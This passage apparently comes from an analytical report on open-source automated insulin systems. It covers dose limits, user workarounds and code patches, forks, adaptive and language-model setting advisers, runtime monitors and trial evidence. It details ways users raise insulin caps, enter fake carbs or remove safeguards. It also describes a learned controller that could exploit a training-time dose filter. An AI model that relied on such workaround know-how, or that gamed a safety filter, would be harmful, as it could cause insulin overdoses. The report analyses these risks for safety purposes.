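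AAPS users can choose a more permissive patient type, or they can raise a relative limit by changing the setting it depends on. If the example person enters 1.4 U/h instead of 1.0 as their highest basal rate, a cap of three times that rate rises from 3.0 to 4.2 U/h. AAPS also once let users write automation rules that switched to 140% of their normal insulin profile. According to AndroidAPS's *Necessary checks after update to AAPS 3.0*, version 3.0 restricted such rules and showed any that were no longer valid in red until the user corrected them.

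Some users leave the limits alone and enter food they haven't eaten. *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, an interview study of women who use open-source systems, quotes a 46-year-old German woman who had used AndroidAPS for two years. She had tried changing her whole profile, without success, and now changes only the basal rate. If that isn't enough, she adds "a few more fake carbs", and the system then "reacts a little more aggressively".

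If the example person enters a 20-gram snack they didn't eat, the controller calculates that they need 2 more units, enough to lower their glucose by 100 mg/dL. Max IOB and the cap on each super micro bolus (SMB) still apply. But in AAPS the fake entry can also switch SMBs on. AAPS restricts SMBs for people whose sensors may give false readings, but allows them while it calculates that the person has food left to digest.

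Users of commercial systems can't edit the controller's code, so false entries are one of the few ways they can make it give more insulin. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes*, a review, links such workarounds with frustration and distrust of the system. It suggests that efforts to trick a system into giving extra insulin "may be more common than realized", because many people hesitate to tell clinicians or even other users. This reluctance is a good reason to expect any survey to undercount the workarounds, but we can't infer from it how common they are.

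Users can also give the system false data unintentionally. In December 2025 Loop and Learn advised locking the phone's date and time settings so that the person wearing the pump doesn't change them "to bypass restrictions or trick a game". A child who moves the clock forward to get round a limit on a game also puts the wrong times on glucose readings and doses, which may cause Loop to stop automatic dosing.

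### Editing Loop's code

The documentation for Loop has a page of edits that users can make to the code, with advice on each. It tells new users to build the unmodified app first, and asks people who need help later to report what they changed. These edits affect dosing or the checks around it:

| What users change | Normal value | Example of an edited value | Advice in the documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
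| Insulin on board at which automatic dosing stops | 2 × maximum bolus | 3 × maximum bolus | The normal value suits most people |
| Share of the recommended bolus given per cycle | 40% | 50% | "This number should never be bigger than 1" |
| How far ahead users can enter a meal | 1 hour | 4 hours | "make sure that they actually arrive" |
| Login before a bolus | required | none | "you are removing an important safety feature" |
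| Extra insulin when a new Omnipod goes on | none | 0.35 units | Start small |
| Insulin action curve | lasts 6 hours for most insulins | none given | Not for novices |

Raising the accumulation limit helps people whose large boluses leak out, such as the person who needs 15 units on board for a meal but whose automatic dosing stops at 10. That person could already reach 15 by giving the last boluses manually, because the limit applies only to automatic dosing. After the edit, the controller can give the extra insulin itself over several cycles, which is convenient at dinner but can also happen when nobody is awake. If the example person made the same edit with a maximum bolus of 8 units, their ceiling would rise from 16 units to 24, enough to lower glucose by 1,200 mg/dL, so the limit would no longer restrain much.

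Raising the share per cycle from 40% to 50% speeds up delivery only modestly. After three doses, the controller has delivered 88% of the original need instead of 78%. But a larger share leaves less insulin to hold back if the next reading shows that the calculation was wrong. At 100%, nothing is left to hold back, and above 100% the controller gives more than it calculated. Loop recommends changing the share by no more than 10 percentage points at a time, and suggests that people who want more than 100% look at their settings and meal entries instead.

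According to Loop, the login helps prevent boluses that people give in their sleep or by accident with the phone in a pocket. The same login protects the therapy settings, so a user who removes it only to bolus faster also lets anyone who can unlock the phone change their dose limits.

The extra insulin for a new Omnipod is for people who used to take a bolus whenever they changed the pump. Loop doesn't count this insulin as insulin on board, so no limit on accumulated insulin includes it. A user can confirm the amount only by counting the pump's clicks, one for every 0.05 units. For the example person, 0.35 units lowers glucose by about 18 mg/dL. For a small child with an insulin sensitivity factor (ISF) of 250, the same dose would lower it by about 88 mg/dL, and the controller's prediction would leave out that drop.

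Users can also widen the guardrails to choose values that the app would otherwise refuse. Some people had a practical reason to want this. An older edition of Loop's page says that anyone who upgraded from version 2.2 with a glucose target below 87 mg/dL had to raise it before version 3 would save the setting. They may have used the lower target for years without trouble.

The code takes guardrail values in mg/dL even if the app displays mmol/L, where the numbers are 18 times smaller. If someone wanted the lowest permitted target to be 4.5 mmol/L and wrote 4.5 in the code, the app would permit targets as low as 4.5 mg/dL. They would notice at once if they made the mistake at both ends of the range, because the dial would show no sensible target, but if only the lower end were wrong, the app would look normal.

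### Ready-made patches

Volunteers have packaged common edits as patches, so users don't have to find the right line of code themselves. An early collection, Fawcett and Barker's *LoopPatches* (2023), added controls to the phone's settings menu, each off by default. Its instructions describe the code as "lightly tested" and state that "There are no guardrails", so the app would accept any threshold a user typed.

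One of these patches, basal lock, helps with persistent highs by stopping Loop from reducing basal insulin while glucose is above a threshold. The instructions recommend a threshold of at least 250 mg/dL and warn that a lower threshold can cause low glucose. Basal lock removes one of the controller's few ways to offset insulin it has already given. If the sensor reading sticks at 260 mg/dL, the sleeping person in the example keeps getting 0.6 U/h when the controller might otherwise give none, and each hour of that insulin lowers their glucose by another 30 mg/dL.

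Another patch makes Loop more cautious. After an hour without basal insulin, the example person has about −0.6 units on board, so the prediction formula adds 30 mg/dL to their expected glucose. The controller may then give insulin to prevent that rise, and some people's glucose drops too low again. The patch lets users count only part of the negative insulin on board. At 50%, the formula adds 15 mg/dL and the controller gives half as much insulin in response.

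*LoopPatches* also let users change the share of the recommended dose that each automatic bolus delivered. The instructions mark this option "NOT RECOMMENDED" and explain that it was included for people returning from FreeAPS, another app. The patches did not support a comma as a decimal separator, a problem similar to the one behind Insulet's 2025 recall of its iPhone app. The volunteers knew about the fault by January 2023 and warned users to enter a period and check that the threshold worked. They also told users to watch the app while testing each patch before letting it run unattended.

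Many of the later patches descend from that collection. Loop and Learn's *Available Customizations* lists 17, several of which only change the display. Two change how large a meal Loop accepts. One lowers the limits, so that Loop warns about meals over 49 grams of carbohydrate and refuses any over 99. The other raises them to 201 and 300 grams. At the example person's carb ratio, the largest meal allowed would require 9.9 units of insulin with the first patch and 30 with the second.

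For children, users often request a patch that narrows the range of overrides, which users set when the body temporarily needs more or less insulin than usual. Loop's normal menu runs from 10% to 200% of usual needs, and the patch raises the minimum to 50%. Loop's predictions can be wrong if an override changes needs by more than a factor of two, especially with a meal on record. If someone edits the menu by hand to include 0% and a user selects it, the app divides by zero and can't make valid predictions until six hours after the override ends.

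Loop and Learn deliberately makes the patch that removes the login awkward to install. People who build Loop in a web browser start from a template with a prepared line for every other patch, and have to type the line for this one themselves. This won't stop anyone who wants the change, but it keeps people from removing the login by accident while choosing other patches.

There appears to be no register of modified builds or of the harm they cause. *Open Source Artificial Pancreas Systems are safe and effective when supported in-clinic* (Samuel, Khan and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that 30,000 people use open-source systems, but it isn't known how many of them have edited a limit. If someone who has edited a limit has a severe low, the developers learn about the edit only if someone reports it. Even after the overdose reported in 2019, the OpenAPS developers couldn't find out which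 system was involved. An absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that an edit is safe.

### Edits that became options

Enough users wanted a different bolus share that Loop now offers an alternative in the app. Loop 3.4, which Pete Schwamb announced on 13 July 2024 according to Loop and Learn, includes an option that increases the share from 20% to 80% as glucose rises. The Loop project suggests that people try this option before they edit the code.

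*LoopPatches* had a cruder version of this, which let users have Loop adjust only the basal rate below a chosen glucose level and give automatic boluses above it. The new option makes the change gradual. It also needs no edited code, so its users all run the same version, which makes problems easier for the developers to reproduce.

A share that depends on glucose makes a false high reading more harmful, because the reading increases both the calculated dose and the share of it that Loop gives. If the controller wrongly calculates that the example person needs 5 units, it gives 2 units at the normal 40% but 4 at 80%, enough to lower glucose by 200 mg/dL. When glucose really is only slightly above target, Loop gives a smaller share with this option than with the fixed setting. BCDiabetes' *FINESSE* (2026) trial will compare three systems in people who rarely enter their meals: standard Loop,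 a version of Loop with this option and another correction feature, and a form of iAPS. The clinic had not begun recruiting as of January 2026.

From Loop 3.10, users also no longer need the smaller patches that show glucose on the phone's lock screen or upload Dexcom readings by default. But new limits also lead users to make new edits, as Loop's accumulation limit did.

### Forks with different limits

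In a fork, one developer changes a limit for everyone who builds the app. Users of iAPS asked for carb ratios below 3 grams per unit. According to the release notes, version 2.2.3 allowed 1 gram per unit "by request", and version 2.2.4 lowered the minimum to 0.1, a change listed among the bug fixes.

This helped people with high insulin resistance, but the old minimum had also limited the damage from typing errors. If the example person types 1 instead of 10, the algorithm calculates 60 units for a 60-gram meal instead of 6. With a minimum of 3, it would calculate 20, which is still far too much. The maximum bolus is now the main protection against that mistake.

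Version 2.2.3 also raised the highest glucose that iAPS could predict from food, from 401 to 1,500 mg/dL. The notes mark this change as a test. Nobody expects to reach 1,500, but the old cap had indirectly limited the dose:

largest calculated need = (highest prediction − target) ÷ ISF

For the example person, the result goes from about 6 units to 28. Max IOB and the cap on each SMB still limit automatic doses. The change probably matters more for meal boluses, because the app's default calculator uses the same predictions.

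Users can also add their own code to the iAPS dosing calculation through a feature called middleware, and many copy that code from someone else. Version 2.3.3 added a red indicator that shows when middleware is active, because less experienced users might forget they had installed it. Version 3.0 shows the SMB share in orange if it differs from the default of one half. These displays don't prevent anything, but they help a user, or a parent looking at the phone, see that the system is not running normally.

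Forks of iAPS have changed it further. mountrcg's *iAPS with autoISF* describes a feature that greatly increases the basal rate for a short time after the user sets a low target and gives a bolus above a chosen size. The feature is for people who use slower insulin and don't want to count carbohydrates. The same fork can replace a zero basal rate with a small one to reduce the risk of ketoacidosis, though this weakens the protection against low blood sugar.

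Switching between apps was common at the one clinic that reported figures. Of the 108 patients whom Samuel and colleagues started on Loop, 36 moved to iAPS, and 10 of those later moved back. Patients may have switched for many reasons besides dose limits. The clinic built the apps for its patients and by default updated them from the latest code at least every 80 days, so a change in a fork could reach people who had never looked at the project's page.

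### The split between iAPS and Trio

By early 2024, contributors to iAPS disagreed about how to check such changes before release. Magnus Reintz described the dispute in a Facebook post on 10 February, which Loop and Learn reprinted. Jon B. Mårtensson, who maintained iAPS in his spare time, decided alone which code to accept and when to release it. As more people used iAPS, Reintz, Theresa Hastings, Mike Plante and others tried to persuade him to adopt peer programming, proper release testing and better documentation. They also brought in Dana Lewis and Scott Leibrand, who had written the original algorithm.

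According to Reintz, who disagreed with him, Mårtensson believed that the new process would slow development and take away his freedom to decide what to do with the app. Reintz described this view generously and agreed about the drawbacks, but still wanted the change because iAPS was no longer just for "a few advanced users". Samuel and colleagues' clinic alone had started 114 people on iAPS by late 2022, 18 of them under 18, which supports Reintz's point.

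On the day of the post, Mårtensson released version 3.0 with all the code from the development branch. Reintz warned that some of it had been tested for only a couple of days, and said that more people should have tried the new features first, especially the bolus calculator and remote commands. The concern about the calculator was reasonable because, according to the release notes, it can recommend a bolus even when the algorithm predicts that glucose will fall below the user's target or safety threshold. Mårtensson knew this and had the app display the predictions beside the recommendation.

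A short test with few people is unlikely to find a rare fault. If a fault appears once in every 1,000 days of use, 20 people testing for two days have about a 4% chance of encountering it, while 300 people testing for two weeks have a 98% chance. Samuel and colleagues see wide testing as a strength of open-source projects, which they argue develop faster because hundreds of users can try a change and respond within days. That works well if those users know they are testing, but Reintz complained that the release went to everyone.

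Loop and Learn responded by changing its build script to let users choose between the latest iAPS and a version marked "tested main", which stayed at 2.3.3 while volunteers examined the new release. Reintz advised anyone who chose 3.0 to carry sugar, spare pumps and insulin pens at all times.

Mårtensson does not seem to have opposed review in principle. On his earlier page for iAPS's *FreeAPS X*, he called the app highly experimental, welcomed contributions and noted "a need for more developers review". But he did not publish part of the algorithm, so outsiders couldn't review it, and mountrcg had to disable one feature in the fork because it needed that part. The rest of the algorithm came in compressed form, which is hard for a person to read, and people can't check or change the limits in dosing code they can't read.

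The group that left started Trio from version 2.3.3 and released it in August 2024 with the whole algorithm open. They placed it with the Nightscout Foundation, a non-profit, to keep it in the hands of the community "rather than a single individual", according to Trio's release notes. Trio refuses a record of injected insulin larger than three times the maximum bolus, which helps catch typing errors. But peer review did not make every limit tighter. Trio also lowered the default glucose threshold below which the controller withholds insulin, from 65 to 60 mg/dL, to bring it closer to the original OpenAPS algorithm.

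Reintz's concession about speed proved fair. Trio's complete rewrite took about two years and three public test versions to reach its first stable release, 0.7.0, in 2026. By then iAPS had gone through several major versions and begun to test some changes for longer. Its *Release 7.0.1* describes a rewrite of one component as "Tested for over 4 months". Hastings had feared that the split would fracture the community, but told a developers' meeting in 2025 that people were still working together. ADCES now treats AAPS, Loop and Trio as the three main open-source systems, and says most others are not thoroughly tested or kept up to date.

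Trio's developers have also removed a protection since the split. Glucose sensors can't report values above a maximum, often 400 mg/dL. When readings stayed at that maximum, Trio stopped giving SMBs and returned the pump to its scheduled rate until the user entered a fingertip measurement. Trio probably inherited this protection from iAPS, which had introduced a similar one in version 2.2.6. According to the notes for Trio version 0.7.0, users rarely entered the measurement, so they went without corrections for long periods (Trio, 2026). The developers concluded that prolonged high glucose was doing more harm than the "theoretical sensor-failure risk".

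They give no counts of either harm, but their reasoning is plausible. People can reach 400 after a missed meal bolus, and those who never announce meals are especially likely to. The example person needs 6 units to return to target from a true 400, and the guard would have withheld all of them. If the sensor is stuck at 400 and no other check catches it, the controller can now build up about 6 units overnight in someone whose true glucose is 120.

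## Placing a learning component above the limits

Some open-source systems also contain an adaptive component, which is software that uses a person's recent data to automatically adjust the controller's dosing settings, such as the basal rate and the insulin sensitivity factor (ISF). It may be a short formula, a trained model or a language model. People want one because tuning these settings by hand is hard. Lal and colleagues list expert configuration and rapid changes in insulin sensitivity among the remaining difficulties for people who dose without announcing meals.

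The caps on rate, dose size and insulin on board still apply to the resulting dose. They protect a person from a bad adjustment as long as the adaptive component can't change them, but some adaptive components can.

### Autosens and Autotune

Autosens, the simplest of them, comes with the OpenAPS algorithm. It compares how glucose has moved with how it should have moved, given the insulin on board. If glucose keeps ending up higher than expected, the person is more resistant to insulin than their settings assume. Autosens turns this into a ratio:

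adjusted basal rate = scheduled basal rate × ratio

adjusted ISF = ISF ÷ ratio

By default, AAPS keeps the Autosens ratio between 0.7 and 1.2, although users can change both bounds. The example person, with an ISF of 50, needs 2 units to go from 200 mg/dL to a target of 100. If Autosens wrongly detects a change in their sensitivity, the controller gives 2.4 units at a ratio of 1.2 and they end up at 80, or it gives 1.4 units at a ratio of 0.7 and they end up at 130. Neither result is dangerous. The range also leaves more room to reduce insulin than to increase it.

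Autosens always starts from the profile, the set of basal rates and ratios that the user entered, so its increases never build on each other. If the profile's basal rate is 1.0 U/h, an Autosens ratio of 1.2 on ten days in a row gives 1.2 U/h on each of those days.

The OpenAPS version analyzes the last 8 hours and the last 24, and uses whichever period shows the person as more sensitive to insulin. This helps limit the effect of a faulty sensor. If readings stick at 250 for one night, the last 8 hours suggest strong insulin resistance, but the last 24 still contain mostly ordinary data, which should hold the ratio down.

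Autotune works more slowly, using weeks of history, and rewrites the profile itself. OpenAPS's original version keeps its results within the Autosens bounds, measured from the settings stored in the pump. With the default bounds, it can raise a rate of 1.0 U/h in the pump to at most 1.2 U/h. But if the user copies the new rate into the pump and runs Autotune again, the limit rises to 1.44 U/h.

The AAPS documentation describes Autosens and Autotune as complementary and recommends running both. But Trio has removed Autotune, because it had not worked as intended for years, since Dynamic ISF was introduced and users could set ISFs and carb ratios that vary through the day. Autotune tries to infer a person's settings from past doses, which is much harder if another component was changing the ISF when those doses were given.

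### Dynamic ISF and AutoISF

Dynamic ISF recalculates the ISF from a person's total daily insulin and their current and predicted glucose, according to the AAPS glossary. The higher the glucose, the lower the ISF and the larger the dose. AAPS has included it as an option in its standard algorithm since version 3.3.0.0, from December 2024. It replaces Autosens because both adjust the ISF.

Dynamic ISF can vary widely. Tim Street, who develops a variant of AAPS, published his own figures in *The world's first digital endo*, a post on his Diabettech blog. His profile ISF is 56, but over fourteen days the dynamic values ranged from 38 to 124. A correction could therefore be anywhere from less than half to almost one and a half times the size his profile would give.

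This makes a falsely high reading more harmful. In the earlier example, a sensor stuck at 250 mg/dL caused insulin on board to settle at about 4 units. If Dynamic ISF lowered the example person's ISF in the same proportion as Street's lowest value, from 50 to 34, insulin on board would settle at 150 ÷ (0.75 × 34), or about 5.9 units. That would be enough to lower true glucose by almost 300 mg/dL while staying within the person's max IOB of 8.

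AutoISF, the experimental algorithm that AAPS confines to development builds, has separate rules that can strengthen the ISF when glucose accelerates, is above target, or stays high for a long time, and after meals. Each rule has a weight that starts at zero, and the maximum strengthening starts at 1.0, so AutoISF changes nothing until the user raises these numbers. AAPS advises extreme care with a maximum above 2.5.

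The rule for long periods of high glucose helps someone whose glucose really is stuck high. But the software responds the same way when a reading stays at 250 because the sensor has failed, so the longer the fault lasts, the more insulin the controller calculates. At a maximum of 2.5, the example person's ISF could fall to 20, and insulin on board would rise toward 10 units until max IOB stopped it at 8.

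AutoISF can also multiply the size limit on each super micro bolus (SMB) by up to five, in this case from 0.3 to 1.5 units. With the ISF at 20, the controller could then put 6 units on board in 15 minutes. With the usual cap, this would take more than 90 minutes, which gives a person or a sensor check much longer to catch the error. AutoISF adds one protection, a threshold that stops SMBs at a chosen percentage of max IOB. At 50%, they would stop at 4 units.

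All these components are formulas that a person wrote, and according to AAPS, the app "does not use self-learning artificial intelligence". AIMI, an experimental variant of AAPS, is a partial exception. At least some versions include a small neural network that calculates a proposed SMB size, and ordinary code then reduces that size to fit a maximum dose and max IOB. There seems to be no published trial of AIMI, so it's hard to judge how well the network doses.

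### LoopInsights

On 13 February 2026, Taylor Patterson opened a pull request asking Loop's maintainers to merge code that would add a language model. In *LoopInsights AI-powered therapy settings analysis*, Patterson (2026) argues that endocrinologists review settings in 15-minute appointments a few times a year, and that many users leave their settings unchanged for months because they don't know where to start.

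LoopInsights summarises 3 to 90 days of glucose, insulin and meal data and sends the statistics to an AI provider the user chooses. The model returns suggestions with reasons. In Patterson's example, it suggests raising the basal rate from 0.85 to 0.95 U/h between 3 and 7 a.m. because glucose rises before dawn. The feature is off by default. It covers the basal rate, ISF and carb ratio, limits each change to 20% of the current value, and keeps a history that lets the user reverse any change.

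In the three normal modes of LoopInsights, nothing changes until the user acts. The user can copy the suggested value into Loop by hand, accept it with one tap after a disclaimer, or open an editor with the value already filled in. A fourth mode, hidden behind a series of long presses, applies suggestions automatically. According to Patterson's project description, *LoopInsights* (2026), it applies only high-confidence suggestions. The model rates its own confidence, so this restriction is weak protection when the model is confident but wrong.

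Patterson later added firmer checks. The code rejects any value outside Loop's permitted ranges, and the automatic mode accepts only values inside the narrower recommended ranges. It also rejects changes of more than 25%. The stated cap is 20%, so it may be partly an instruction to the model, with code enforcing only the 25% limit.

The proposal was still open on 8 May 2026, and the maintainers had not commented publicly on whether a language model should advise on insulin. The next day, Patterson closed a related proposal, *FoodFinder AI-powered & barcode food identification for carb entry* (2026), citing new rules for contributors. LoopKit's *Contributing to Loop* calls for small, focused changes and rules out pull requests that are "largely AI-generated". Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had written LoopInsights to Patterson's design, and the proposal ran to 233 commits (saved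 sets of changes).

The rules cover how people write code for Loop but don't restrict what the code may do, so a carefully written, well-tested language-model adviser would comply with them. Patterson thanked the maintainers for the clear signal and moved the work to a fork, LoopPowerPack's *LoopWorkspace*, which offers LoopInsights as an optional feature. Anyone can therefore build it without the main project's review.

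The fork also includes AutoPresets, which switches on an override when the phone detects that its owner is walking or running. The user doesn't have to approve each switch, but the software can only choose among presets that the user selected in advance, so it has far less room for error than a model that can propose any number.

### What language models suggest

In April 2026 Street tested whether language models can work out settings from data. He sent five models a total of 1,950 requests, using a week of records from each of three users. He reports in Diabettech's *Five AI models, three users, one finding* that the suggestions mostly followed textbook averages. One model recommended an ISF of 49 to 51 for all three users, although one used 45 and the other two used values between 90 and 163. Nine times in ten, a model's suggestion was closer to its own average across the three users than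 to the person's own setting.

When Street included the users' current settings in the prompt, the models' suggestions came much closer, but partly because they repeated those settings. Two of the three users don't log meals, so their data couldn't show their carb ratios. The models' responses sometimes noted this but still suggested a ratio. Three users are too few to show how common the problem is, but the finding is relevant to LoopInsights, which includes current settings in its request. A model that only repeats the settings does no harm, though the user may take the answer as confirmation that they are right.

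Patterson cited Street's work and changed LoopInsights in response. The instructions now require the model to make no suggestion if the data are insufficient. The code also discards a suggestion if its explanation contains a phrase such as "insufficient data" but its confidence is rated medium or high. This check catches a mistake only if the explanation contains such a phrase. The same revision wrongly describes Loop to the model as "oref-based". Loop has its own algorithm, and a reviewer who knew it well would probably have noticed the error.

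Street's later test, in *The world's first digital endo*, used a paid Android app called TuneMyBG, which packages a user's data for a chatbot, supplies four prompts and checks the answer. Street ran the process up to fifty times with each of eleven models, all on his own record. The tidier data helped. At least 96.8% of the figures the models quoted were in the file, whereas in April no model had quoted more than two thirds of glucose values correctly.

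The advice still varied from one run to the next. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed Street's ISF in 20 of 48 conversations, to fourteen different values between 30 and 180. The lowest would have nearly doubled every correction dose, and the highest would have cut it by two thirds. A 20% cap would have helped by keeping each of these values between about 45 and 67. Some models were much steadier. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 recognised in all but one of their combined conversations that evening insulin was causing the lows after midnight, and left the overnight settings alone.

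### Small steps that add up

A cap on each change doesn't limit the total. If software raises a basal rate by 20% and the new rate becomes the starting point for the next rise, then:

rate after *n* rises = original rate × 1.2ⁿ

After four rises, the rate is 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.07 times the original, although no single change exceeded the cap.

For the ISF and the carb ratio, a lower number means more insulin. Four successive cuts of 20% would take the example person's ISF from 50 to 20.5, making each correction 2.44 times as large. The same cuts would take their carb ratio from 10 to 4.1, raising the dose for a 60-gram meal from 6 units to 14.6. All these settings are within Loop's recommended ranges, so LoopInsights's check on absolute values would not catch them.

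New data should normally stop such a series of increases. If the first increase was a mistake, glucose runs lower, and the next analysis should suggest a reduction. But the controller withholds insulin whenever glucose falls, so average glucose can look fine even when the basal rate is too high. Some errors also push every analysis in the same direction. If a sensor reads too high, for example, the person keeps appearing to need more insulin.

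A model's bias toward textbook values is another such error. For someone with an ISF of 150, five successive cuts of 20% would lower the setting to 49, close to what Street's models gave as typical, and make corrections three times too strong. The five cuts would take about ten weeks with the default of 14 days of data for each analysis, or about two weeks with the minimum of 3 days.

The remedy is to measure the cap from a value that only the user can change, as Autosens does. The software could store the basal rate of 1.0 U/h that the user last set and refuse anything above 1.2 U/h, however many times it has run. A user who needs more would have to set a new baseline. Approving each small step is a weaker safeguard, because each step looks reasonable compared with the one before.

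### Limits that rise with the settings

In the OpenAPS family, the same four rises would also raise the limit on the basal rate, because the software calculates that limit from the basal rates in the profile. In Loop, the user enters the maximum, which the table assumes is 4 U/h.

| 20% rises so far | Highest scheduled rate (U/h) | OpenAPS limit of 3 × that rate (U/h) | Loop's maximum (U/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
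| 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 6.2 | 4.0 |

OpenAPS also limits delivery to four times the current scheduled rate. The example person's scheduled rate during sleep goes from 0.6 to 1.24 U/h, which raises that limit from 2.4 to 5.0 U/h. Their body still needs only 0.6 U/h, so a fault could now give them 4.4 U/h too much instead of 1.8, and offsetting the excess would take 44 grams of sugar an hour instead of 18. The cap on each SMB also doubles, from 0.3 to 0.62 units.

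An AAPS user would still have some protection. The personal maximum basal rate that AAPS recommends, 4 U/h here, is a fixed number, so it would become the tightest limit on the rate. The pump's maximum of 6 U/h would also stay the same.

Loop's fixed limits don't fully protect against a scheduled rate that is too high. Loop, like OpenAPS, measures insulin on board relative to the scheduled rate, so once that rate is 1.24 U/h, the 0.64 U/h the person doesn't need no longer counts toward any limit on accumulated insulin. After some hours, about 1.3 units of this uncounted insulin are active, enough to lower glucose by 65 mg/dL.

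The schedule also stops being a safe fallback if software has doubled it. If the phone's battery died at night, the pump would go back to the doubled rate of 1.24 U/h with no controller to hold back insulin, and the example person's glucose would fall by about 32 mg/dL an hour.

An adaptive component must therefore not change the values from which the software computes its limits. One way to do this is to keep two copies of the profile. The component adjusts one copy, which the controller uses to calculate doses. The limits, the count of insulin on board and the fallback rate are all based on the other copy, which only the user can edit. Autosens mostly works like this, because it doesn't change the profile. The exception is the cap on each SMB, which AAPS calculates from the basal rate that Autosens has adjusted. But with the ratio limited to 1.2, the cap can rise only from 0.3 to 0.36 units.

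Some software lets a model propose the limits themselves. TuneMyBG has a model give a verdict on 23 settings, including max IOB. In Street's test, Gemini 3.6 Flash proposed lowering his max IOB of 25 units in 49 of 50 conversations. It suggested 7 units in 27 of them and values between 4 and 15 in the others. Its reasoning usually relied on a daily total of 20 units instead of the true figure of about 36, because the app had left out basal insulin. Four other models never proposed changing the limits.

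Lowering max IOB reduces the risk of an overdose, so these errors were mostly on the safe side, although a limit of 4 units could be too low to cover a meal. The app would also have accepted a dangerous value, because it checks only whether all 23 rows are there, whether the current values match and whether the main recommendation is one of five permitted words. An ISF of 180 would pass these checks, as would one of 56. In a statement on large language models for the UK's Diabetes Technology Network, Street tells clinicians that people must carefully review any AI-suggested change to pump settings, but TuneMyBG gives users little help with that review.

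### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Engineers who build aircraft and industrial machinery face the same difficulty with controllers that are too complex to verify. One approach is runtime assurance, in which a small, trusted program watches the complex one while it runs and overrides it when necessary. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has three parts:

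- a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify
- a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers understand thoroughly
- a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the system back to safety. For insulin, this means switching well before glucose is low.

Suppose the simple controller does nothing except shut off basal insulin for two hours. For the example person asleep, that withholds 1.2 units. A rough rule for the most insulin on board that it can still recover from, without letting glucose fall below 70, is:

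recoverable insulin = (glucose − 70) ÷ ISF + basal insulin withheld

At 120 mg/dL, this gives (50 ÷ 50) + 1.2 = 2.2 units, and the monitor would allow a dose only if it kept the total below that. At a true glucose of 250 mg/dL, the limit would be 4.8 units. The real limits would have to be somewhat lower, because withholding basal insulin takes time to work.

This rule is much tighter than a max IOB of 8 when glucose is normal, and it loosens when the person needs more insulin. But it relies on the sensor reading and the ISF, and either may be wrong. If the sensor reads 250 when true glucose is 120, the monitor allows 4.8 units instead of 2.2. If an adaptive component has changed the ISF from 50 to 20.5, the monitor allows 3.6 units at 120 mg/dL, enough to bring true glucose to about zero even with the basal rate shut off. The monitor therefore needs its own copy of the ISF, and a fixed cap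 is still useful as a backup in case the sensor reading is wrong.

A safety filter is a variant that corrects the complex controller's command to the closest permitted dose instead of replacing the controller. The dose caps in AAPS already work this way, and would limit a neural network's doses the same way. IINTS AF, an open-source toolkit for developing insulin algorithms, also applies fixed safety rules to the algorithm under test, so that researchers can examine its dosing before the algorithm runs on a real device.

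A filter works regardless of how the component above it calculates a dose, so a developer who replaces a formula with a neural network doesn't have to prove anything new about the network. The developer only has to show that every dose the filter permits is acceptable. This is easy to show for a single dose of 0.3 units but not for a whole night of such doses, so the filter must also track the total.

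### Learned controllers in people and in simulation

Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to choose insulin doses by imitating an existing controller. Fifteen adults used each controller for 20 hours, in random order, and their glucose was in range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. A trial this small and short could not detect a rare fault. But because the network was trained to copy the original, its developers could give both the same inputs and compare the doses before anyone wore it. They could not test a component that keeps learning from its user this way, because it has no original to match.

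A larger group used AIDANET, a system based on a neural network, without giving boluses before meals. Ciplamed's *Conference Highlights* reports that 34 people aged 14 to 53 used it under supervision for five days, and that the researchers analysed 301 of their meals. The study examined how the carbohydrate, fat and protein in a meal affect glucose afterward. It shows that people can use such a system under supervision. Because it did not compare the network with another controller, it provides little evidence about whether the system is more or less safe than a conventional one.

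Reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and learns from a score such as the time glucose spends in range, is further from everyday use. Early in training it gives some dangerous doses, so researchers train it on simulated patients. Denes Fazakas's doctoral thesis describes a controller of this kind that uses only sensor data and reliably kept glucose within safe limits in experiments. Sarkar (2025) added a language model to a reinforcement-learning controller. The combination kept glucose in range for longer than the learned controller alone, and did about as well as methods that require people to count carbohydrates. It also explained its doses, and a clinician praised the explanations, which can help someone notice a mistake but don't limit the dose.

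A filter can also affect what such a controller learns. Suppose that during training, a filter caps every dose at 0.3 units and the score depends only on the resulting glucose. The controller can then request 5 units whenever glucose rises without lowering its score, because the simulated patient gets only 0.3. It performs well in every test with the filter in place. If a user later finds the cap too tight and raises it to 1.5 units, the controller starts giving five times as much insulin, though it never learned when doses above 0.3 units are too large. Developers can reduce this risk by lowering the score whenever the filter reduces a dose, and by testing the controller with looser caps than they intend to ship.

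## Testing whether the systems are safe: the trial and user-study evidence

Researchers have followed more than 2,000 users of open-source insulin systems, and on average those users did well. But each study tested a complete system, in which the controller, the sensor, the user's training and the dose limits all affect the result. None measured the effect of the limits alone.

### The CREATE trial

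The best evidence for the open-source systems comes from CREATE, a randomised trial in New Zealand reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). The trial assigned 97 people aged 7 to 70 to either a modified version of AndroidAPS or a pump and sensor without automation. Over 24 weeks, time in range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% for the 44 people using AndroidAPS and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% for the other 53. After adjustment for differences between the groups, AndroidAPS users spent 14 percentage points more time in range, or 3 hours and 21 minutes more a day. Dana Lewis of OpenAPS co-wrote the paper, but her involvement is unlikely to explain a gap this large in a randomised trial.

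Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because 44 people followed for 24 weeks add up to only about 20 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year). If an event never happens during a study, a standard rule gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ person-years

For CREATE, the highest plausible rate is 3 ÷ 20, or 15 events per 100 person-years. The control group then switched to the open-source system too, and nobody in the trial had a severe low in the next 24 weeks. That brings the total to a little over 60 person-years and lowers the highest plausible rate to about 5 per 100. The trial can't show whether automation makes severe lows rarer, because the control group had none before switching.

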